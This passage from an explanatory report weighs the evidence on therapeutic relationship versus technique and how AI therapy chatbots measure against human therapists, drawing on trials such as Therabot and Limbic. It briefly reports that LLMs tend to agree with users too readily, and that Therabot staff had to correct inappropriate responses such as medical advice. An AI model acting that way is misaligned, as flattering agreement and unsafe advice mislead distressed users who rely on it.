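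The 8% measures the alliance's contribution to recovery only if the alliance caused all of the association. Patients who already feel better may rate the alliance higher as a result. The timing of the ratings gives this some support, since the correlation was 0.30 when patients rated the alliance near the end of treatment and 0.22 when they rated it in the first five sessions. The early figure, which corresponds to about 5% of the variance, is fairer to use because improvement has had less time to influence the rating.

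Flückiger and colleagues also looked at 66 studies that reported the correlation before and after adjusting for other factors, such as how ill patients were at the start and how much they had improved early in treatment. The correlation fell only from 0.25 to 0.22, so early improvement doesn't seem to explain most of it. But researchers can adjust only for things they measured. Somebody who trusts people easily may get on well with the therapist and also have friends who help with recovery, and few studies measure that.

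One way around the problem is to compare patients with themselves. If a patient's symptoms tend to fall after sessions in which the alliance was unusually good for that patient, a trusting personality can't be the reason. Several studies have found this pattern. But *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms* (2022), which pooled data on individual patients, describes influence in both directions, with fewer symptoms also predicting a better alliance later. *Improving treatment outcomes for adolescents with borderline personality disorder* reports that the association has also held up in instrumental-variable analyses, which are designed to reduce the influence of unmeasured causes. The alliance probably contributes something to recovery, and 5% of the variance is a generous estimate of how much.

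The alliance also covers more than the relationship. By definition it includes agreement on goals and tasks, and one common questionnaire item is "We agree on what is important for me to work on". A therapist who explains graded exposure well and helps the patient see the point of it will score higher on such items. *From Therapeutic Factors to Mechanisms of Change in the Creative Arts Therapies* reports a related objection that common and specific factors are too entangled for anyone to assign each a separate share of the benefit. For example, a patient may trust a therapist because the technique makes sense, and that trust may in turn help the technique work.

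The studies also used 39 different questionnaires to measure alliance, and the best-established ones share less than half their variance with each other. Two trials that both report a strong alliance may therefore not have measured quite the same thing.

### Removing one part of a therapy

Component studies test technique more directly. Researchers randomly assign patients to a full therapy or to the same therapy with one part missing. For example, CBT for depression usually combines cognitive restructuring with behavioural activation, the treatment in the SUMMIT trial. In cognitive restructuring, patients question their gloomy interpretations. If the full version works better than restructuring alone, behavioural activation must be responsible for the difference. Random assignment avoids the doubts that surround the alliance correlation.

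Ahn and Wampold published the first meta-analysis of such studies in 2001. It included 27 studies and found no significant difference between therapies with and without the component. This result became central to the common-factors case, because if removing the supposedly active ingredient makes no difference, it is hard to believe that the ingredient was active.

Later reviews have had more mixed results. A 2013 review of 66 studies again found that removing a component made no significant difference, but that adding one to an existing therapy produced a small benefit. Another found that full treatments for depression outperformed reduced versions, with an effect size of 0.21. In three of its studies, patients did better when behavioural activation was added to cognitive restructuring.

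Most of these trials were far too small. A trial needs roughly 16 / *d*² patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of *d*. For *d* = 0.21, that is about 360 per group, or more than 700 in all. According to Cuijpers and colleagues, all but one of the depression studies had less than a fifth of the patients they needed, and most of the comparisons had less than a tenth. The exception, which added emotion regulation training to CBT, found a benefit. Only one of the 16 studies had a low risk of bias.

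A meta-analysis can make up for small trials by combining them, but these trials tested different components. Suppose one component in ten is essential and the other nine have no effect. The average effect of removing a component would then be close to zero, and a reader would wrongly conclude that none of them matters.

### The case for technique

Defenders of technique also object that an overall tie between therapies can hide differences in particular disorders. Tolin's 2010 meta-analysis of 26 trials found CBT better than psychodynamic therapy, though not clearly better than interpersonal or supportive therapy. The advantage remained after he adjusted for the researchers' preferences, but it appeared only in patients with anxiety or depression.

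Researchers have made many more comparisons since. The table shows some of the meta-analyses that Cuijpers and colleagues collected. A positive effect size means the therapy in the second column did better than the one in the third.

| Disorder | Therapy | Compared with | Comparisons | Effect size (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | CBT | Other therapies | 41 | −0.01 (−0.10 to 0.08) |
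| Depression | Non-directive supportive therapy | Other therapies | 30 | −0.20 (−0.32 to −0.08) |
| Anxiety disorders | CBT | Other therapies | 13 | 0.14 (−0.08 to 0.35) |
| Eating disorders | CBT | Other therapies | 11 | 0.31 (0.16 to 0.46) |
| PTSD | Trauma-focused CBT | Other therapies | 10 | 0.48 (0.14 to 0.83) |
| PTSD | CBT | Eye movement desensitisation and reprocessing (EMDR) | 11 | −0.43 (−0.86 to −0.01) |
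| Psychotic disorders | CBT | Other therapies | 22 | 0.16 (0.04 to 0.28) |
| Psychotic disorders | Befriending | Other therapies | 11 | −0.37 (−0.60 to −0.13) |

The Dodo bird verdict, which holds that different therapies work about equally well, looks right about CBT for depression. The estimated difference between CBT and other therapies is almost exactly zero, and the confidence interval extends no further than 0.10 in either direction. The verdict looks wrong for PTSD, where trauma-focused CBT beats other therapies by 0.48. That is more than the cautious estimate of therapy's whole effect on depression (0.43).

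Exposure may explain the PTSD result. The two treatments that seem to do best, trauma-focused CBT and EMDR, both have patients confront the trauma, though in EMDR they do it while following a moving object with their eyes. EMDR's apparent advantage over CBT is hard to interpret because the trials disagree strongly and the confidence interval nearly reaches zero. Therapists also use exposure for phobias and OCD, and it is hard to see how someone could lose a fear of dogs without going near one.

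A supporter of the contextual model can accept all of this and call the exposure a healthy action. That narrows the dispute to whether patients with PTSD or a phobia need exposure in particular, or whether any convincing treatment that gets them to do something healthy would help as much.

The rows for supportive therapy and befriending are the most relevant to AI helpers. Both treatments offer warm attention without much of a plan, and both did worse than therapies that had one. The medical model predicts this because the active technique is missing. The contextual model also predicts it, because patients have no explanation to believe in and nothing in particular to do. So supporters of either model should expect little from a chatbot that is only friendly.

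When a comparison produces a winner, one reply from Wampold's supporters is that the loser may not have been a bona fide therapy. For example, an early meta-analysis found CBT superior for depression, but the advantage disappeared when Wampold and colleagues counted only bona fide alternatives. This can't explain the gap between CBT and EMDR, since both are clearly bona fide.

Their other reply is that people who run trials often believe in one of the treatments, which is known as researcher allegiance. They may give that treatment more sessions, better-trained therapists or closer supervision without meaning to cheat. A review of 29 meta-analyses found a correlation of 0.26 between researchers' allegiance and the results of their trials, equivalent to an effect size of 0.54, which is larger than any gap in the table. Some of the correlation may arise because researchers come to prefer treatments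 that really are better. Still, allegiance is a good reason to distrust a small advantage for the treatment the researchers favor.

Allegiance can also affect the other side, since Wampold co-authored the alliance meta-analysis. If his supporters can attribute every difference between treatments to allegiance or a weak comparison treatment, no trial could count against them. These explanations are persuasive only when someone has checked the trials in question, and Cuijpers and colleagues point out that no one has done so systematically.

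### A near-tie in social anxiety

The 2013 trial *Psychodynamic Therapy and Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy in Social Anxiety Disorder* randomly assigned 495 patients at five German universities to CBT, psychodynamic therapy or a waiting list. To guard against allegiance effects, the investigators at every site included experts in both therapies. Patients in each therapy group averaged about 26 sessions.

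The treatments were different. In CBT, patients role-played feared situations, watched themselves on video and gave up "safety behaviours", such as wearing make-up to hide blushing. In psychodynamic therapy, the therapist linked the anxiety to a pattern in the patient's relationships, such as wanting approval while expecting humiliation. Raters who watched videotapes of the therapy without knowing which treatment it was confirmed that the therapists had followed their own approach.

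| | CBT | Psychodynamic therapy | Waiting list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remission | 36% | 26% | 9% |
| Response (a fall of at least 31%) | 60% | 52% | 15% |
| Average fall on the social anxiety scale | 29.1 points | 22.6 points | 5.2 points |

The response rates look high compared with the 32% for social anxiety disorder in the previous section, mainly because a response required a 31% fall in symptoms rather than a 50% fall.

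CBT had a statistically significant advantage in remission but not in response. Both differences were smaller than the minimum the researchers had defined in advance as meaningful. The therapist seems to have mattered more than the type of therapy, since differences between therapists accounted for 5% to 7% of the variance in outcomes, compared with 1% to 3% for the choice of therapy.

For every ten patients treated, CBT produced one more remission than psychodynamic therapy, a difference that would matter to a health service with thousands of patients. On the anxiety scale, CBT's lead over the waiting list was 23.9 points, and psychodynamic therapy's was 17.4, almost three quarters as large.

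The remaining quarter could reflect better technique, but the therapists also differed. About a third of the CBT therapists had used their manual before the trial, whereas the psychodynamic manual was new to everyone. CBT still had an advantage after adjustment for this difference. The psychodynamic therapists had much more general experience (8.0 years against 1.7), but this evidently did not lead to better results than CBT.

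We can't credit the common factors with all of the first three quarters either. The psychodynamic therapists encouraged patients to confront the situations they feared, but never went with them or rehearsed with them. Some exposure probably took place in both groups, so part of what the two therapies shared may have been a technique.

### Why equal results do not settle the question

Even if all therapies had exactly equal outcomes, that would not show that common factors are responsible. Cuijpers and colleagues point out that therapies could achieve the same result in entirely different ways. Depression affects how people think, what they do and how they get on with others. One therapy may start with thinking and another with relationships, and an improvement in either may spread to the rest. In that case, the contextual model would be wrong even though the Dodo verdict was right.

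Averages can also hide differences between patients. If half of all patients do better with treatment A and half with treatment B, a trial that assigns them at random will show no difference on average, even though each patient has good reason to care which treatment they get.

Most trials were also too small to detect a realistic difference between therapies. Patients with depression begin to notice a difference at an effect size of roughly 0.24, and by the formula above a trial needs well over 500 patients to detect one that small. The average trial comparing CBT for depression with another therapy had 52 patients. It could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.79 or more, which is as large as the average benefit of therapy over control conditions in the published depression trials (0.77). Pooling trials in a meta-analysis solves this problem where there are dozens of comparisons,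 as in the first row of the table, but too few trials have a low risk of bias to pool those alone.

Cuijpers and colleagues set the strictest standard for showing what causes recovery. To show that the alliance does, researchers would have to show that it improves before patients recover, that a stronger alliance leads to more recovery, that no third factor explains both, and that changing the alliance in an experiment changes the outcome. They would also need a convincing theory of how the alliance produces recovery. In 2019, Cuijpers and colleagues concluded that no common factor and no specific technique had met all of these conditions.

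The evidence on how specific techniques work is hardly better than the evidence on the alliance. Cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT) is supposed to relieve depression by changing how patients think. A meta-analysis of 26 studies found that patients whose thinking changed more also recovered more, but on most measures other therapies and antidepressants changed patients' thinking roughly as much as CBT did. Changed thinking could be how all of these treatments work, or it could be just another symptom that clears up when depression lifts.

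Rumination, or repeatedly going over the same worries, is a more promising case. In a meta-analysis of 36 studies, CBT reduced rumination more than treatments such as medication and counselling, especially when therapists designed the CBT for that purpose. This links a particular technique to a specific change in patients, but it doesn't prove that they recover because they ruminate less.

The evidence is too weak to say what percentage of therapy's benefit comes from the relationship. Michael Lambert's 1992 pie chart, which many clinicians still like, attributes 30% of patients' improvement to common factors, 15% to techniques, 15% to expectation and 40% to events outside therapy. Lambert based these numbers on a general impression of the literature. Researchers who later tried to calculate the shares for depression attributed about half of the improvement to common factors and 17% to specific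 techniques. But that estimate depends heavily on researcher allegiance, and most of the trials behind it had methodological problems.

Recent work has not resolved the dispute. *Determining What is Common* (2025) still considers the Dodo bird verdict mostly supported, but objects that long lists of common factors group the factors by convenience. A list that includes warmth, feedback, practice and facing one's fears covers almost everything a therapist might do. *Beyond effectiveness in eHealth trials* asked healthcare workers what had helped them in a programme for psychological distress that combined digital self-help with a human helper. They most often mentioned confidence in the programme and getting on well with the helper, ahead of exercises such as mindful breathing and problem-solving. The researchers say this finding can't settle the matter, and people's accounts of why they got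 better are no more reliable than their accounts of whether a treatment worked.

The relationship and the technique probably both matter, and the balance depends on the problem. For depression, there is little sign that the choice among established therapies makes much difference. For PTSD, and probably for phobias and OCD, there is a good case that patients need to face what they fear.

### What each view predicts about an AI helper

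If technique accounts for most of therapy's benefit, an AI helper that correctly guides someone through graded exposure should achieve most of what a therapist would. A pleasant manner would be useful mainly for keeping people in treatment, and without technique it should do little for a phobia, however much users enjoy the conversation.

In the contextual model, the second and third routes seem open to an AI helper because it can give a believable explanation and suggest healthy actions. In *Psychotherapy*, an address on psychotherapy as a humanistic treatment, Wampold makes the patient's new and more useful explanation of their difficulties central to his model. If these routes are open to AI, two convincing treatments delivered by the same AI should work about equally well, and either should work better for people who expect it to help.

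The first route is more doubtful. Wampold describes the real relationship as one in which both people are genuine with each other, and an AI may have nothing to be genuine about. It also lacks a face, which a patient could judge in a tenth of a second. Wampold's *Humanism as a common factor in psychotherapy* (2012) links the core of all therapies to evolved human characteristics, including connectedness and the tendency to influence one another socially. On a strict reading, an AI helper can never offer everything a therapist does.

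On a looser reading, only the patient needs to have the evolved characteristics. People might respond to warm and attentive words whatever produces them, much as they cry at films. Alliance questionnaires record what the patient perceives, and *Therapeutic alliance, empathy, and genuineness in individual adult psychotherapy* (2018) found that the alliance is stronger when patients see their therapist as empathic. If perception is enough, an AI helper could also work through the first route, at least until the user considers what they are talking to.

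The alliance research allows a rough estimate of how much a weaker relationship would affect outcomes. If the early correlation of 0.22 is entirely causal, and an AI helper's alliance is one standard deviation weaker than the average therapist's, its users' outcomes would be 0.22 standard deviations worse. That equals the loss from seeing the weaker of the two therapists in the previous section, whose patients had a response rate of 34% rather than 43%. The loss could be larger if users felt no bond at all, because the research covers better and worse relationships with people and provides little evidence about having none.

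Researchers can also use AI helpers to test whether warmth causes improvement, by randomly assigning users to a warm version or a merely polite one that gives the same explanations and exercises. This experiment is very difficult with therapists. Flückiger and colleagues consider it unethical to assign patients to a deliberately poor alliance, and a therapist who tries to be less warm will probably change other things as well. If the warm version produced better outcomes, that would be stronger causal evidence than any correlation from human therapy, though it would apply directly only to AI.

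If an AI helper and a therapist did equally well, the result would be harder to interpret. The AI might have supplied a relationship, or it might have made up for a weaker bond in some other way, such as by having people practise every day instead of talking to them once a week.

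## Which people should the AI be compared with?

A finding that an AI helper does as well as a therapist means little until we know how good the therapist is. In the invented trial, 52% of a good therapist's patients responded and 34% of a weak one's. Many people who confide in an AI would not have seen a therapist at all, so the fairest comparison for them may be with a friend, or with nobody. Comparing the AI with each of the six main candidates for the baseline would answer a different question.

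| Baseline | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Fixed standard | Is the AI helper good enough, whatever people achieve? |
| Best practitioners | How much better could the help be? |
| Competent practitioner | Would a supervisor accept this work from a qualified therapist? |
| Typical practice | Would the average patient do better or worse than with the present service? |
| Lay helpers | Is it better than talking to a friend or a volunteer? |
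| Realistic alternative | Would this person be better off with the AI helper than without it? |

A fixed standard needs no data on human performance, although somebody has to choose the level. England's talking therapy service, for example, aims for 75% of patients to start treatment within six weeks and 95% within 18. In June 2026, 85.2% started within six weeks, according to NHS England, so the service met its six-week target regardless of how fast other countries' services were.

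Comparing an AI helper with the best therapists shows how much it could improve, but not what patients would lose by using it, because few of them would otherwise have seen a therapist that good. By the earlier estimate, only about one therapist in 80 gets results as good as the imaginary ideal therapist's.

A competent practitioner is one whose work an experienced supervisor would accept. The evidence below suggests that many therapists don't work at that level in most sessions, so "competent" and "typical" may be different baselines, though people often treat them as the same.

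Lay helpers include friends, volunteers and peer counsellors. In *Therapy as an NLP Task* (2024), for example, psychologists compared single CBT sessions led by LLMs with sessions led by human peers. Lay helpers aren't necessarily a low standard, since the warm college professors and the briefly trained nurses and midwives did well against experienced therapists.

### What people get without an AI helper

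Most people with depression do not have a course of therapy as a realistic alternative to AI support. Santomauro, Vos and colleagues (2024), in *Service coverage for major depressive disorder*, estimated that only 9.1% of people with major depression worldwide got "minimally adequate treatment" in 2021, defined as either a month of medication with four visits to a doctor or eight visits with any professional. That left about 208 million of the 229 million cases without it. The share treated was 27.0% in high-income countries and 2.0% in sub-Saharan Africa. It was above 30% in only seven countries and below 5% in 90.

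These estimates rest on surveys in 31 countries, and a statistical model supplied the figures for the other 173, so the figures for many countries are rough. People without adequate treatment may also get some help. In Belgium, 35.7% of people with an anxiety disorder received some treatment but only 11.2% received adequate treatment, according to *Mental health service coverage and gaps among adults in Europe*. The eight-visit threshold is also fairly demanding. Patients who finish a course with the English service average 8.4 sessions, so many would not reach eight visits through therapy alone.

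Waiting times vary as much as coverage does. Ahmed (2026), a British health minister, told Parliament in *Mental Health Services* that people who started with the English talking therapy service in 2024–25 had waited an average of 21.5 days for a first appointment. Children wait far longer. The NHS Alliance, which publishes digests of health service statistics, reported that 417,996 children and young people in England were still waiting for a first contact with mental health services in the three months to April 2026. Their median wait so far was 328 days, up from 280 a year earlier. NHS Providers had put the median at 321 days in January.

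The children's figure overstates the typical wait because it counts those in the queue on a given day, and a child who waits two years is far more likely to be counted than one who gets an appointment within a week. About 220,000 children had a first contact in those same three months. Even so, an adult in England and a 15-year-old in the same house can have very different alternatives. If the adult will see a therapist in three weeks, an AI helper that replaces the therapist should do about as well as typical practice. For the 15-year-old, it may only have to be better than months of waiting, at least until the appointment comes.

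Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, proposed a general test of this kind in *The Best Available Human Standard*, an essay in the newsletter One Useful Thing, when GPT-4 was the leading model. He asked whether the best AI available at a particular time and place would do better than the best human who is actually able to help. For instance, someone with a business idea but no experienced co-founder might get useful help from an AI that is much worse than a good co-founder. Mollick was more cautious about mental health and did not think the AI systems of the time could provide mental health care well or safely, but he pointed out that "for many people, the Best Available Human is nobody".

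The best available human can be better than the help someone would realistically use without the AI. For example, a teenager may never speak to their school counsellor. Even when nobody is available, the alternatives to an AI helper include self-help books and computerised CBT courses. The courses had an effect size of 0.23 over usual care in the 2013 meta-analysis.

An AI helper can also change what people do next. Someone who feels slightly better after a week of chatting may not ask for a referral. If that person would otherwise have had therapy, then therapy is the realistic comparison, even though nobody was available on the night of the first conversation.

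How much an AI helper improves outcomes depends on who uses it. Take 100 people with depression in a high-income country, and suppose that the 27 with adequate treatment respond at the rate found in therapy trials (42%) and the other 73 at the rate found in control groups (19%). About 25 of the 100 will respond. Now suppose the AI has a response rate of 30%, which is worse than therapy. If all 100 people used it and nothing else, 30 would respond, with eight more responders among the people without adequate treatment and three fewer among those who gave up their treatment. If only the 73 used it, the total would be 33.

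These rates are only illustrative, because adequate treatment can mean medication and many people in control groups received some care. But the example shows how an AI helper can improve the average result while making some of its users worse off.

### One chatbot and four verdicts

*Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models* (Herbener, Zachariae and colleagues, 2026) best shows how much the baseline matters. The team tested a chatbot on real people for a full session, whereas earlier researchers had mostly asked judges to rate short replies to fictional cases.

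*Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study of 65 university students with mild to moderate distress, such as anxiety about giving presentations, worrying or perfectionism. Each had one 30-minute CBT session by text, with 49 messages on average. A second model ran in the background, tracked the time and prompted the chatbot to move on. The chatbot established a connection, identified what kept the problem going, tried an intervention and wrapped up.

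Trained graduate students then read the transcripts and scored them on the Cognitive Therapy Scale, a standard measure of how skilfully a therapist delivers CBT. It covers general skills, such as warmth, and specific ones, such as applying a suitable technique. The maximum score is 66, and the usual pass mark is 40. For the human baseline, the researchers pooled 18 earlier studies in which raters had scored therapists on the same scale.

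The chatbot's adjusted average was 38.1 and the therapists' was 40.3. The researchers also compared the chatbot separately with the studies they judged high quality and those they judged medium quality. The averages marked "about" in the table are estimates calculated from the published effect sizes, which imply a standard deviation of roughly 7.4 points.

| Baseline | Average or pass mark | Effect size of the chatbot | Verdict on the chatbot |
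|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark | 40 | – | Narrowly fails on average; 30 of 65 sessions pass |
| Therapists in all studies | 40.3 | −0.296 | Worse |
| Therapists in high-quality studies | about 38.7 | −0.083 | No significant difference |
| Therapists in medium-quality studies | about 34.3 | 0.516 | Better |

"High quality" here describes the research, not the therapists. The chatbot came close to the therapists whose scores are most trustworthy, and those therapists seem to have scored slightly lower than therapists in general.

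The overall comparison used 17 studies, six of high quality and five of medium quality. The therapists' average score across all 17 is higher than their average in either of these groups, so therapists in the other six studies, presumably the weakest, must have scored much higher, perhaps in the mid-40s. The chatbot's overall deficit therefore seems to come mainly from the least trustworthy studies.

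But the high-quality studies don't establish that the chatbot was equal to the therapists just because the difference wasn't statistically significant. The published p-value of 0.506 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.33 to 0.16, which includes a deficit as large as the overall one.

The human average also barely passes. If therapists' scores follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation, about 48% of their sessions fall below 40, compared with 54% of the chatbot's. Someone who rejects the chatbot because it fails more than half the time should be almost as worried about the therapists. Either much human CBT is inadequate, or a cutoff of 40 is a poor guide to what patients need. The SUMMIT trial gives some support to the second possibility, because closer adherence to the manual had no detectable relationship with recovery.

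The chatbot and the therapists also had different strengths, which the total score doesn't show. The chatbot did better than the therapists on general skills such as expressing empathy, validating feelings and working collaboratively, but worse on skills specific to CBT. It often failed to identify the beliefs behind a problem, guide students towards their own insights or fit a technique to the individual. Its quality also varied a lot between sessions, which surprised Herbener.

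Several features of the study make the comparison uncertain, and they don't all favour the same side:

- The raters knew they were scoring an AI. That could have made them harsher or more indulgent.
- The scale was made for audio or video recordings. Text has no tone of voice, which probably makes warmth harder to judge, though warmth was where the chatbot did best.
- The students' problems were mild, and nobody was suicidal or severely hopeless. This probably helped the chatbot, if the therapists in the earlier studies had more difficult patients.
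- The session lasted half an hour, while a CBT session often lasts an hour. The chatbot had less time to show everything the scale rewards.
- Different raters scored the therapists, in different studies, and may have had different ideas of what deserves a high mark.

The researchers also ran the chatbot on their own equipment, so it can't have been one of the strongest models, which companies don't let outsiders download. A better system might have scored higher. LLMs tend to agree with users too readily, and Herbener thinks a proper assessment would need to cover this. The scale has no item for it, because therapists rarely need marking down for that fault.

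The study measured how skilful the sessions looked, not whether the students got better. Herbener told Dolan that similar competence scores do not mean a chatbot and a therapist are equally effective.

### What makes a human baseline sound

Weak human baselines are common throughout AI research. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (*Position*, 2025) reviewed 115 human baselines using a checklist based on measurement theory. They concluded that existing methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to support the frequent claims of "super-human" performance. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (*A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, 2022) had earlier complained that machine learning researchers had no agreed way to measure what people can do.

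At a minimum, the human baseline needs a reasonable sample of people. Psychiatric News (2025) describes a comparison in which 75 mental health professionals rated CBT transcripts without knowing that AI was involved. The human therapist was rated very skilful by 43% of them, and ChatGPT-3.5 by 16%. But the human baseline was a single experienced psychiatrist with one role-playing patient. With 75 raters, the study could estimate the quality of those two transcripts fairly precisely, but it couldn't show whether another psychiatrist would have done as well.

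When the outcome is symptoms, the therapist effect determines how much the number of therapists in the baseline matters. If the effect is 5%, therapists' average results have a standard deviation of about 0.22. A baseline of one randomly chosen therapist will then differ from the true average by more than 0.22 about one time in three, however many patients that therapist sees. The typical error falls to 0.09 with six therapists and 0.04 with 30. The errors are probably larger for competence scores, which depend more directly on the therapist.

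*A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial from the company Limbic that had a stronger design but few therapists. The trial randomly assigned 227 people to a live session with an ordinary LLM, an LLM with Limbic's added software, or a licensed CBT therapist. Twenty-two clinicians scored anonymised transcripts on a similar competence scale, and the LLMs with Limbic's software scored higher than the therapists. On one set of ratings, 74.3% of these AI sessions scored above the top tenth of human sessions.

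This result is better evidence about competent practitioners working by text than about the best practitioners. There were only six therapists, according to Emora Health, a provider of therapy for young people. Nobody had selected the six as the best in the profession, and the top tenth of their sessions may have come from one or two of them on good days.

Herbener and colleagues drew on therapists from 18 studies, but those therapists saw different patients under different conditions and were assessed by different raters. Limbic's researchers tested humans and AI with the same kind of client, the same format and the same blind raters, but included few humans. A study with both a wide sample of humans and equal conditions would be expensive, which is probably why neither team ran one.

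Equal conditions are hard to define. The therapists in Limbic's trial had to type, so they could not use their voices or watch the client's face. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* discusses the distinction between performance, how well someone does on a task, and competence, the underlying ability. A good therapist can perform badly when limited to typing. Typing is the right condition if the question is who gives better support by text. But a clinic deciding whether to replace its face-to-face sessions should compare the AI with therapists working as they normally do.

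Effort and incentives can distort the comparison too. Therapists who know that experts will score their recordings may prepare more carefully than usual, which would raise the baseline above typical practice. A therapist who will see a stranger only once, for a study, has less reason to try to fully understand the problem. Developers can test many sets of instructions for their AI and enter the best one, while the therapist gets a single attempt. Researchers can reduce this advantage by fixing the AI's design before the test and telling developers and therapists in advance how the sessions will be scored.

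Good reporting at least lets readers spot these problems. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, asks developers to report how many people took part in the human baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had and how their test differed from the AI's. Developers without a human baseline must explain why and give another reference point. Almost all of this would apply to therapy too. A report on an AI helper would state, for instance, that the baseline was six licensed therapists who worked by text.

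### How clinics compare themselves with trials

Psychotherapy researchers have long faced a similar problem. A clinic wants to know whether its patients improve as much as they should, but it can't put half of them on a waiting list to find out. Clinics usually use benchmarking instead: they compare their patients' improvement with reference values from published research.

The calculation uses a pre–post effect size, which is the average score at the start minus the average at the end, divided by the standard deviation at the start. If patients average 18 at the start and 12 at the end, with a starting standard deviation of 6, the pre–post effect size is 1.0. Because this number includes recovery that would have happened without treatment, it is usually much larger than the effect sizes from randomised trials and can't be compared with them.

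Minami, Wampold and colleagues (2007), in *Benchmarks for Psychotherapy Efficacy in Adult Major Depression*, used clinical trials to calculate separate benchmarks for patients who completed treatment, everyone who started it, and people on waiting lists. A clinic can therefore see how close it comes to trial results and whether its patients improve more than untreated people do. The researchers also separated the benchmarks by type of questionnaire, because the choice of questionnaire affects how large the improvement looks.

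A year later the same group applied the method to depressed patients in an American managed care health plan. *Benchmarking the Effectiveness of Psychotherapy Treatment for Adult Depression* (Minami, Wampold and colleagues, 2008) reported results ranging from 80% of the benchmark, for patients who had another disorder and took no antidepressants, to 112%, for patients who had only depression and took antidepressants. Ordinary care looked roughly as good as care in trials, although nobody knew which therapies the patients had received.

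Later researchers built benchmarks from ordinary services, which makes them a direct measure of typical practice. In *The Effectiveness of Psychological Interventions Delivered in Routine Practice*, Gaskell, Simmonds-Buckley and colleagues (2022) found 252 studies and calculated an average pre–post effect size of 0.96 for depression. Among outpatient services, the average for depression was 0.94, with the top quarter at 1.68 and the bottom quarter at 0.46. The bottom figure is not far above the 0.37 by which waiting-list patients improved in the depression trials. Some of those services may have had patients who were harder to treat, but matching them would still be a small achievement for an AI helper.

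Suppose the users of an AI app improve by 0.70, while people on a waiting list improve by 0.37 and patients in an average outpatient service by 0.94. The app's result is then (0.70 − 0.37) / (0.94 − 0.37), or about 58%, of the way from the waiting list to the outpatient service. This is more informative than saying that users "improved significantly", because people on a waiting list would also improve significantly if the group were large enough.

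The choice of benchmark can still change whether a service looks better or worse than average. *Enhancing Clinical Depression Treatment Outcomes* describes an outpatient clinic that first compared its results with a published average of 1.26 for depression treatment in ordinary services, then switched to 1.51, from a newer and larger meta-analysis. Gaskell's 0.94 is a third average for roughly the same thing. A service with a result of 1.20 would be well above Gaskell's average but well below 1.51. The meta-analyses probably differ in which patients they cover, which questionnaires they use and whether they count dropouts, so an evaluator needs to choose the one that best matches the service on these points before seeing the results.

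The clinic fell short of the stricter benchmark from 2019 to 2021. Its staff changed how they worked, and in 2022 and 2023 it was no longer worse than the benchmark. AI developers could use the method in the same way, because they update their models every few months and a good result for one version may not hold for the next. Repeating a benchmark comparison is also much cheaper than running another randomised trial.

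The comparison should also account for how severe people's symptoms are when they begin. A Norwegian service comfortably exceeded England's 50% recovery target, according to *Prompt mental health care, the Norwegian version of IAPT*, but it had an easier task because only 77% of its patients were ill enough at the start to count as clinical cases, compared with 92.4% in England. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy says that an American group of services that pool their results leaves out mild cases by calculating effect sizes only for clients in the most severe 75% at intake. An AI app with many mildly distressed users would need a similar rule before anyone compared it with a clinic.

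Benchmarks for change also don't measure whether patients end up well. McAleavey et al. (2019) therefore compared the improvement of 9,895 clients of university counselling centres with trial results, and their final scores with those of people without such problems. Getting users into the normal range could serve as a fixed standard for an AI helper, alongside a comparison with typical practice.

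*Evidence-Based Mental Health at Scale* compared a digital programme for employees with before-and-after results from both psychotherapy and usual care. The usual-care comparison is meant to show whether the programme adds anything to what people would normally get.

Even a well-matched benchmark can't show that the AI helper caused the improvement. People who choose to download an app may be more motivated than those whose doctor referred them to a clinic, or may have sought help during a worse week. Only random assignment can account for such differences when nobody has measured them.

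## How have AI helpers done in randomised trials?

At least 20 randomised trials have tested generative chatbots for mental health, and others have tested scripted ones. Most compared the chatbot with little or no help, and on average the chatbots reduced depression by a small to moderate amount. Trials that compare an AI with human therapists are rare. The most informative one, from Stockholm, was too small to show whether written feedback from an AI was as good as feedback from therapists. It also detected no benefit from feedback at all.

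### Therabot against a waiting list

Therabot was the first generative therapy chatbot with clinical results from a published trial. The Dartmouth team used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*). The researchers randomly assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could still open it without prompts for another four.

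About 95% of people given the chatbot tried it, and those who did sent an average of 260 messages and spent about six hours on it. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) equates this to about eight therapy sessions.

Therabot users improved more than people on the waiting list in all three conditions, at both four and eight weeks. Their depressive symptoms fell by an average of 51%, anxiety symptoms by 31%, and concerns about weight and body image by 19%. The effect size for depression at four weeks was 0.845, which means that, if scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Therabot user had about a 72% chance of doing better than a randomly chosen person on the waiting list.

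Nicholas Jacobson, the senior researcher, compared the results with "gold-standard cognitive therapy" from outpatient providers, but the trial didn't assign anyone to cognitive therapy. The 51% also includes improvement that would have happened anyway, and people who answered an advertisement for an app may differ from outpatients.

The effect size is a better basis for comparison, provided that the control conditions match. Against a waiting list, therapy's average effect on depression is 0.95, slightly more than Therabot's 0.845. Therapy's effect against usual care is 0.63, and comparing Therabot's 0.845 with that figure would make Therabot look better than human therapists only because the controls differ. Usual care beats a waiting list by about 0.29, so Therabot's effect against usual care might be nearer 0.55, which is below therapy's 0.63. This is a rough guess, because nobody has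 tested Therabot against usual care.

The matched comparison is also imprecise. The margin of error on the effect size would have been about 0.28 in either direction if all 210 participants had been in the depression comparison, but only some were, so the true margin is wider. Therabot could be clearly worse than the average therapy in waiting-list trials, or somewhat better.

The people who built Therabot also ran the trial, and researchers' allegiance to a treatment can inflate results in chatbot research, as it does in psychotherapy research. They also supervised the chatbot closely, so the trial tested it in combination with a clinical team. Staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate responses, such as medical advice. Heinz and colleagues call for a comparison with in-person therapy of similar length, and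 for a control group that gets an active treatment.

In August 2026, Therabot was still available only in approved research studies, according to Valley News' *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026), and Heinz could not say whether it would ever reach the market.

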